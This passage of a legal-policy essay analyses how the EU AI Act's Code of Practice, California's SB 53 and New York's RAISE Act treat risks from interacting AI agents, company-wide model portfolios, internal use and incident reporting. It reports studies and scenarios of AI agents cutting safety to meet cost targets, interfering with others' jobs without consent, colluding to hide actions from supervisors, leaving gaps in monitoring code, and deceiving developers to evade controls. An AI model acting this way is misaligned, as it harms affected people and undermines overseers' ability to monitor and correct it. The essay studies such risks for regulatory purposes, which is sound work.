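However, Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so a signatory could measure what its model can do without ever measuring whether it tends to collude. The helpers in an evaluation only have to be equivalent to the real ones, so a simple program might stand in for another model. And a supplier's agent that the purchasing agent meets in a marketplace isn't really a tool. The measure's examples of evaluation methods include simulations, but none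 mentions several agents.

The argument for a test is strong when customers are known to build teams of agents, because a test without the team wouldn't match the expected use. It is weaker for agents that meet by chance, because the signatory could foresee these meetings without knowing which agents will be involved or what their goals will be.

### What a test of one model can miss

A group's result can depend on the combination of its members' choices, which testing each member separately cannot reveal. For example, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), 24 groups of nine agents sent requests to resource A or resource B, or waited. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B.

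In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number. In another, the experimenters redistributed the same 24 numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts overall, and the total number of requests to A hardly changed, at 158 against 160 out of 216. But when agents in the same group saw different numbers, their choices varied enough for nine groups to finish every job. If all the agents in each group had chosen alike, no group could have finished, even with the same total number of requests to A.

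Srinivasan and colleagues studied a more realistic kind of teamwork. They gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on copies of one model. They repeated this with five Claude models from Anthropic, usually about 30 times for each model and arrangement.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Those goals were incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

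(27 x $4,000 + 73 x $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and most teams chose less safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

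The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest drop in safety, 3 points, while the other four models dropped 12 to 17. Someone who knew how Mythos Preview behaved alone and how its teams did on the news task would have had no warning of the sepsis result.

Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the program, so teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the gap to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news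 task.

A developer could object, with some justification, that these failures come from how the team was organised, which is up to the customer. Naming one coder as safety lead and having the manager write a safety document brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. Peer review and a group chat didn't do so reliably. But if organisation matters, the developer also has a reason to test a few common arrangements, so it can tell customers which ones to avoid.

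However, customers can't always organise the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a team in which each person had an agent with a single agent that served everyone. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

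When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

In the clinic results, a small change in the setting made a large difference. When each urgent patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 92.8% of cases and the single agent in 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams succeeded in 56.9% and the single agent in 92.6%. The gap grew from 4 percentage points to almost 36, although the model was the same.

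Paliskara and colleagues also observed conflict, which is on the Code's list of tendencies. In the shared-budget setting, agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer that looked only at the group's total output would have missed the problem. A Claude model judged whether the other agents had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

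Neither study measured a systemic risk. A badly shared computing budget is far less serious than a disaster. Both studies also report results for one model at a time, so they provide little evidence about groups that combine different models. They do give good reason to doubt that a safe result for one agent carries over to a group. Such tests are also expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents took about 3.4 billion tokens. The expense is a serious obstacle for most researchers, but much less of one for a company that trains frontier models.

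### Can a capability tier cover a risk between models?

Under Measure 4.1, signatories use tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define these tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. They can use different criteria instead of tiers only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk isn't one of the four specified risks.

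Suppose a thousand hospitals use purchasing agents that run on copies of one model. When news of a drug shortage arrives, every agent orders three months' supply at once. Each order is reasonable on its own, but together they make the shortage much worse. This risk to public health is not one of the four specified risks, so instead of capability tiers the signatory could use a limit on, for example, how much a simulated shortage may worsen.

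If two agents instead colluded to hide their actions from their human supervisors, that would probably come under loss of control, which is a specified risk. The signatory would then need a tier based on capabilities. It could add a measure of how often agents collude, but the Code doesn't require one.

Gardhouse and colleagues place collusion and coordination failures in the Code's list of capabilities, but the Code lists both as propensities. The difference matters because a tier must include capabilities but need not include propensities.

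Still, a group's abilities might count as a capability of the model. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of agents exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers substantially more often than single agents did. A signatory could define its cyberattack tier by what a hundred copies of its model can do together, which would be a better measure if an attacker could easily run that many. It is harder to describe what a model does with a rival developer's model as a capability of the first model.

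Measure 4.1 also requires signatories to justify why their tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. They must take into account everything they learned while identifying and analysing the risks. A signatory that knew its agents colluded would have to consider this even if its tiers left collusion out, but one that had never tested for collusion would have no such finding to consider.

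### Does a joint risk "stem from the model"?

The Code requires signatories to assess risks "stemming from the model". A signatory could argue that a danger arising only when its model interacts with a rival's stems from the combination rather than from its model. The Act's definition of systemic risk gives this argument some support, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code's recital limiting the chapter to providers of models also gives it some support.

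A risk can stem from a model even if other factors contribute to it. The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to one "alone or in combination with other factors", and it lists interactions with other AI as such a source. Listing them would be pointless if risks that a model creates jointly with other AI didn't count. Article 55 of the EU AI Act likewise covers risks and their sources that may stem from the "use" of models with systemic risk. The plural "models" is only weak evidence that the article covers joint risks, since laws often use the plural for a whole category.

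The broader reading is better on this point. The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is a more serious obstacle. If teams of much older models fail in the same way, a provider can argue that the failure isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The two tasks in *Aligning AI Teams* gave conflicting evidence on this. The three most capable models had by far the largest drops on the sepsis task, but the most capable model had the smallest drop on the news task. A provider would therefore need to assess each kind of failure separately.

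Legal scholars have found the definition of systemic risk unclear more generally. In a 2025 paper presented in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis warns of confusion over the source of a risk and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Christoph Winter, general editor of the Cambridge Commentary, accepts in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation.

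The Code's drafting history adds to the uncertainty. Hacker and colleagues describe its list of risks as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted to give equal attention to other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. Most of the four specified risks reflect the first group's concerns. Less dramatic failures involving several agents, such as jointly treating some customers unfairly, would have to qualify under the Code's broader types of risk.

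The AI Act deals with interaction more directly in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 15(4), which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, particularly errors caused by "interaction with natural persons or other systems". The duty falls on the system's provider. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of agents, describes draft Commission guidance that would treat several AI systems with linked actions as one high-risk system.

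Article 55 has no comparable wording. A provider could argue that the legislature deliberately left it out for models, since it mentioned other systems elsewhere. But the omission is probably weak evidence of intent, because the Code supplies nearly all the detail for Article 55.

### California and New York

AGORA's text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act use the same wording on this subject. Neither act specifies how to set up tests, so a large frontier developer can test one model at a time and need not consider how that model behaves among other models.

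The acts exclude certain risks from the definition of catastrophic risk, but interaction between models isn't one of them. They exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software, which presumably includes another company's model, but only if the frontier model didn't materially contribute to the harm. So a developer may take joint risks into account, and a disaster involving two models could still come under the acts, depending on how much each contributed.

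New York's new office can add reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. It could ask developers to disclose whether they tested how their models interact with other models. It would have a firmer legal basis for this than for ordering the tests.

### Copies, related models and rivals

How far a law can reach depends a good deal on whose models are interacting.

| Models involved | AI Act and Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
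|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Can be part of that model's own systemic risk | Can be part of the model's catastrophic risk, but no duty to test copies together |
| Several models of one developer | Each model with systemic risk needs an assessment, with the others as possible sources of risk | One framework covers all the developer's frontier models, but may assess them separately |
| Models of different developers | Each signatory considers the interactions of its own model | Each developer assesses only its own frontier models |

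Copies of one model are the easiest case, because signatories already have to assess a model's versions together. The developer can run the test without asking anyone else for access. The agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, also came from a single developer.

A developer that combines several of its own models can easily test them together. Suppose its most capable model writes code and a small, cheap one checks the code for security flaws. Article 55 of the EU AI Act may not apply to the small model, but the assessment of the large model should consider what happens if the small one tends to approve whatever it receives. The California and New York laws would treat the small model like any other software if it took less than 10^26 operations to train.

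When two models come from different developers, each signatory can buy access to the other's public model, and the Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. But the Code doesn't require a joint test, and neither signatory has a right to the other's unreleased versions or test results. Each could carefully assess its own model and conclude that it was safe without anyone having examined how the two models interact. The AI Office is better placed than either company to test this, because it receives both Model Reports and can request access to both models, but it has no duty to do so.

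## What must be assessed across a whole company?

A developer can inspect all of its own models, though not its rivals', so a law could reasonably expect it to consider its own models together. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Code of Practice each require one set of procedures for all of a developer's most capable models. The two state laws also require large developers to address the risk from using those models internally. None of the three clearly requires a developer to assess the total risk its models pose.

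### One framework for all the models

Under AGORA's text of SB 53, one safety framework must cover all of a large frontier developer's frontier models. Several of its ten topics concern the company more than any one model:

- internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the framework;
- cybersecurity that protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, by outsiders or by the company's own people;
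- how the company finds and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Security is hard to assess one model at a time. If a developer keeps several models on the same computers, one thief may be able to take them all. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. The developer only has to describe its approach and follow it.

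Signatories of the Code also write one Framework, which must take into account the models they are developing, selling or using. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, a signatory must finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. The signatory then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The American frameworks are public, but a developer may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

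In its EU Framework, the signatory must also estimate, for each risk with capability tiers, when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. If its best model is in the second tier for cyberattacks, it has to say roughly when it expects one in the third. This estimate covers the company's whole line of models, including some that it hasn't built yet.

At least once a year, the signatory must check whether the Framework will remain adequate for the next 12 months and whether its staff have followed it. It must record each failure to follow the Framework and the reason. Neither California nor New York specifies what a developer must examine in its yearly review.

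### Models that only staff use

A company's staff may use a model long before its public release, or use one that is never released. They may also give it access to the company's code and computers. A model that writes the company's monitoring software could, for example, leave a gap that lets its own actions go undetected. Tests of the version later released to customers might miss this.

A large developer in California must cover internal use in its framework and describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a frontier model "extensively internally". SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Giving the model to every engineer would almost certainly count, but a trial by 20 researchers might not.

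A developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that made none might have nothing to send, but it would have trouble showing that it had followed its own framework. It has more freedom over how often it assesses. If its framework provides for one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries may contain nothing new.

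The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them.

New York keeps all of these duties. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's framework language as the same as California's, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is somewhat stricter in places.

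| Subject | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for summaries | Three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Three months, or another reasonable schedule if the office agrees |
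| Passing summaries to other agencies | No express power; the act mentions only incident reports and employees' reports | The office may do so, and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
| Statement about the company | None | Names, addresses, owners and contacts, renewed at least every two years |

A developer in California could choose to report every six months and defend that schedule as reasonable if anyone objected, but in New York it would need the office's agreement first.

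The statement about the company contains nothing about risk. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one names only owners of 50% or more. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. It will also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public should at least be able to see which companies count as large.

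### When internal use counts in the EU

In the EU, unlike in California and New York, a developer has duties for a model it never releases only if its internal use of the model counts as placing it on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that use must be essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the EU.

Suppose a developer never sells a model but uses it to screen every message sent to its public chatbot. If the chatbot couldn't run without the screening, the model is probably essential to a service and counts as placed on the market. A model that sorts job applications from people in the EU would probably count too, because it affects their rights.

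A model that helps build the next model is much harder to classify. The developer could argue that research isn't essential to anything it sells today, and that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission could reply that a model that writes much of the code for the company's products is essential to them. I think the developer has the better argument if the model only runs experiments. That result is awkward because a model doing AI research with access to the company's computers is more worrying than one sorting job applications.

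If the internal use counts, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment and a Model Report before that use begins. If it doesn't, the AI Office may still learn something about the internal model from two documents, though neither replaces an assessment of that model. The Framework must take into account models that the signatory uses, and the Model Report for a released model must describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ from the current ones.

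### Who is responsible inside the company?

Under Commitment 8 of the Code, a signatory must decide who manages systemic risk at each level of the company. It has to assign four responsibilities, and the Code presumes that it has done this properly if it adopts an arrangement like the following:

- Oversight: a committee of the board supervises how the company manages risk.
- Ownership: executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
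- Support and monitoring: another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks that work and isn't in charge of research or products.
- Assurance: an internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

Separating the risk officer from the product executives should keep any one person from having to choose between meeting a launch date and heeding a warning. The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of this is staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

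The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. It compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act only require a developer to describe its governance practices, so the developer could put one executive in charge of both products and risk. Even in the EU, though, Commitment 8 is about who does the work, and no measure requires a chief risk officer to add up the risks from different models. An officer who reads the report on every model is still well placed to notice that several small risks have become a large one.

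### Does anyone have to add up the risks?

Suppose a company has five models and accepts a model if it has no more than a 2% chance per year of contributing to a major cyberattack. Each model has a 1% chance, so each one passes. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model contributes to an attack is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9% per year

That is more than twice the limit for a single model. But the risks may not be independent. If all five models had the same safety training and attackers found a way round it, they might fail together. The chance of at least one failure could then be close to 1%, but the failure would be much worse. The total could also be lower if the same attackers would use whichever model was available. To get a useful figure, the company would have to study how its models are connected as well as test each one.

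Measure 4.1 of the Code comes close to requiring this, because "the overall systemic risk" must also be acceptable. But the measure is about risks "stemming from the model", in the singular. The natural reading is that a signatory must consider one model's cyberattack risk together with that model's other risks, but doesn't have to include the risks from the signatory's other four models.

The rules for reviewing the Framework support the same conclusion. A signatory must bring its yearly review forward if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks from "at least one of their models" are unacceptable. A company that doubled its number of models while keeping each one under the limit wouldn't meet that condition. The AI Office could reasonably reply that the review must assess whether the Framework suits the risks from the signatory's plural "models", and that the Code's purpose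 is to control systemic risk. But the signatory could fairly answer that the Code doesn't mention a combined limit.

Commitment 7 allows a joint Model Report for models that can't be understood separately. This might suit a large model whose answers always pass through a smaller model that blocks dangerous answers. The AI Office would then see in one document how much the large model's safety depends on the smaller one. But a joint report doesn't change the test for whether the risks are acceptable.

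In California and New York, the internal-use duty comes closest to requiring a company-wide assessment, because it covers risk from the developer's "frontier models", in the plural. A developer could assess them all together, which would make sense if the models work on the same code, or assess each one separately and submit the summaries together. The separate approach is easy to defend because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a frontier model", in the singular.

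### A company-wide report in practice

Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than these laws require. Anthropic published its second report of 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report deals with three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with important access acts against its developer's intentions; AI that speeds up AI research; and help with chemical or biological weapons.

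Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's report also covers Model 2, which was unreleased. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall, and that only Anthropic used it. System cards usually accompany a release, so a reader who relied on them might never have heard of Model 2.

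Some of the problems in the report were failures by the company. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that they weren't running on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the model wouldn't have revealed this, because the fault was in where Anthropic had applied the filters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* lists other lapses, including a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

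Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a narrower scope. It rates the risk from automated research as low because the model is well below the level of the company's human researchers and speeds up research in line with current trends. For its misalignment rating, it refers readers to the August report. The company-wide report can also cover models that aren't its main subject. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report includes sections on "models other than the featured model" and on overall risk.

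METR produced two outside reviews of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its November work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

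*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of a factor just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

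METR also made its own estimate of how quickly the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks. Most of the team judged that by October the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. One piece of evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, or 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions. METR's subjective estimate was that roughly 80% of the speed-up was due to AI.

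These figures describe a series of models and the company that built them. Testing any single model couldn't have produced them, because the danger is how quickly each model leads to the next. METR used internal records, interviews with staff and the unreleased models' scores, and didn't need to test those models itself.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but without that evidence readers have to rely heavily on its judgement.

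Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, have voluntarily let METR look at their internal use of AI. They took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use themselves, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

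## When does harm count as the work of one frontier model?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover a disaster only if it involves a frontier model doing one of three listed things and a developer's handling of a frontier model materially contributes to the harm. Many other people and models may also be involved. The EU's test is looser, because a signatory of the Code of Practice must report an incident if its model led to serious harm, even indirectly.

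The American definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines which dangers a large frontier developer has to cover in its safety framework and risk assessments. The developer can leave out any harm that doesn't meet the definition, however serious. The definition doesn't determine who pays for a disaster, and New York's act doesn't give injured people a right to sue under it.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

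AGORA's text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) define the term in the same words. The risk must first be "foreseeable and material", but neither act sets a numerical threshold. A one in a thousand chance of killing 10,000 people would surely be material and a one in a trillion chance surely wouldn't, but in between the developer has a lot of discretion. In tort law, which governs liability for injuries, foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. A court would probably use a similar test here, so a developer would struggle to call a method of attack unforeseeable once researchers had published it.

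The two harm thresholds, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property, are separate, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. Property can be intangible, but under New York's act a fall in share value doesn't count.

The harm must also arise from "a single incident", which neither act defines. Insurers have fought over a similar problem, because many policies set a limit for each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers spent years in court over whether two planes hitting two towers were one occurrence or two. In 2004, juries gave different answers for insurers with different policy wording. SB 1047, a California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, avoided the problem for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by counting the damage from a series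 of attacks together.

One of the three kinds of listed conduct covers cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to break into a hospital's computers and checks each step, the attack has human oversight and so seems to fall outside this category. A model that ran a chemical plant carelessly and poisoned a town probably wouldn't be committing murder or assault either. Crimes usually depend on a state of mind, and the acts give no guidance on how to apply that to a model. Their only test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it.

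Both acts exclude three kinds of risk, including risk from lawful activity of the federal government and risk from information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer.

The third exclusion covers harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. This adds less than it appears to, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, though by what the developer did with its model rather than by the model itself. If a model only formatted a report for a hacking tool, its developer could rely on the exclusion.

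SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, and its text made clear that other software included other models. SB 53 omits those words. The omission probably changes nothing, because a model is software in any ordinary sense, though a developer could argue that it matters.

### What "materially contribute" means

Neither act defines the phrase. American tort courts usually start with but-for causation, under which an act is a cause of an injury only if the injury wouldn't have happened without it. This test works badly when either of two causes would have been enough. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, each large enough to have destroyed it alone. The house would have burned even if one of the fires had never started, so neither is a but-for cause, and whoever lit them would escape liability. Courts have generally rejected that result.

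The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose two models each give an attacker a complete and correct recipe for a nerve agent, and the attacker checks one recipe against the other. The attack would still have happened with only one of the models, but both contributed to it.

The nearest American equivalent to "material contribution" is the "substantial factor" test, which both California and New York use. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. In Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois (1997), the California Supreme Court applied the test to the case of a worker who had breathed in asbestos from several companies' products. The claimant didn't have to prove whose fibres had started the cancer, only that the defendant's product had been a substantial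 factor in the total dose, and so in the risk.

If courts interpreted "materially contribute" in the same way, the test would differ from but-for causation in two ways. It could include a model that wasn't necessary for the harm, like either source of the nerve agent recipe. It could also exclude a model whose contribution was necessary but trivial, such as translating one harmless email between the plotters. But the court in Rutherford warned against using the word "substantial" to dismiss a small but real contribution, so a developer couldn't rule out its model's contribution just by showing that others had contributed more.

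The analogy is imperfect because a tort court looks back at an injury, while a developer assessing catastrophic risk has to predict one. The developer can't know what other software will be involved, so it has to estimate how much its model would add to the harm in plausible cases.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

In both states, there are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gets unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
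2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

One injured person is enough for the first and third kinds, and the fourth requires no injury. But if a thief copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, the developer wouldn't have to report it, even though the thief could misuse the copy for years.

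It is unclear whether the second kind covers an attack that kills 30 people but could have killed thousands. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm passes the threshold. But the wording is just "harm resulting from" such a risk, so a regulator could argue that a smaller disaster of the same kind counts.

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

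The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer doesn't have to explain what other models or software were involved.

### Models that someone else has modified

Suppose a company downloads a frontier model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and offers it to customers, one of whom uses it in an attack. The original developer has to report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, but neither act specifies whether a modified copy is still one of them.

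Governor Hochul wrote in her December 2025 approval memo that an incident report, "if any", on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). That suggests she thought the reporting duty could extend to modified models, although "if any" leaves room for doubt. Neither the amendment nor the current reporting section contains this clause.

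The omission probably matters little in practice. A developer that knows nothing about an incident has no duty to report it yet, and it can admit in a short statement that it doesn't know what the other company changed. But the memo isn't part of the act, so a developer can't treat it as a guarantee.

### What New York changed

The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", which required that at least 100 people be killed or seriously hurt, or that damages reach $1 billion. Sixty deaths could therefore count under the amended act but not under the original. In most other respects the original was broader:

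- The harm didn't have to come from a single incident.
- The dangerous conduct could be that of any AI model, even a small one, if the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm.
- The conduct could be any crime under the state's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or helping someone else commit such a crime.
- A theft of weights could be reportable without an injury, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

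The original also had a special rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist using the model. That harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The rule covered only humans, so if the intervening actor had been another company's AI agent, a court would have had to decide on general principles whether the harm counted.

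The New York State Senate's June text required a developer to describe in detail how it tested for several dangers beyond the model alone. These included whether the model could "be combined with other software" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm, and whether someone could use it to create another frontier model that would increase that risk. A developer could hardly have met this requirement by testing the model only in a chat window. The June text also prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley notes that the amendment removed this ban.

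The amendment also removed the testing requirement and the rule on human actors. It kept a clause that lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, but the clause gives a court no test for deciding whether the developer is right.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers systems, a model's provider may have to report what happened in a system that another company built.

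The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code sets the deadlines for a signatory's first report:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

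The time limit runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory doesn't need proof that the model led to the harm, because a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough.

Measure 9.2 requires the signatory to describe the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident, and the model's involvement. The signatory's final report must add a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The signatory only has to do this to the best of its knowledge, so the Code has a general version of the clause that New York left out. Several developers can report the same event, each describing its own model's part without having to accept blame. How much a model was involved affects how much staff and money the signatory should devote to the incident, but a small role doesn't remove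 the duty to report.

"Indirectly" has no stated limit. A model indirectly leads to a death if a doctor follows its wrong reading of a scan and the patient dies. A chatbot that recommends a restaurant is also part of the chain of events if a driver crashes on the way there, but no sensible signatory would report that crash. Many cases will fall between these two examples.

### Four cases

The table shows the likely result in each case, assuming that the frontier model is also a model with systemic risk, its developer has signed the Code, and New York's act is in force.

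| Case | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers' models each supply half of a weapon protocol | Clear if each half is expert-level help; otherwise for a court | Depends on whether each developer could have foreseen and prevented the attack | Clear: both report |
| 100,000 frauds total $2 billion | For a court: are they a single incident? | Covered if the model acted without meaningful human intervention | For a court if the individual losses are small |
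| A frontier model directs a smaller model that does the damage | Probably covered | Clearly covered | Clear: the frontier model's developer reports |
| An agent fails because of the deployer's software | Clearly not covered | Clearly not covered | For a court: was the model involved enough? |

In the first case, an attacker gets the first half of a protocol for a biological weapon from one company's model and the second half from another's. The attacker releases the weapon and 200 people die. Causation is easy to establish under SB 53, because the attack would have failed without either half. But if one half was already in textbooks, the exclusion for public information may protect the developer whose model supplied that half.

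A court might have to decide whether each model gave "expert-level assistance". Giving half of a difficult protocol probably qualifies, since the definition covers assistance and not only complete instructions. But a careful attacker could split the work into questions that any biology student could answer, and get an expert-level result only by combining the answers. It would then be hard to say that "a frontier model" gave expert-level assistance, although the two models together did. Under New York's original text, the developers would have argued instead that no reasonable safeguard could have caught such innocent questions. In the EU, both signatories must report the deaths within 10 days of learning that their models were involved. They might not know about each other, but the AI Office would have both reports.

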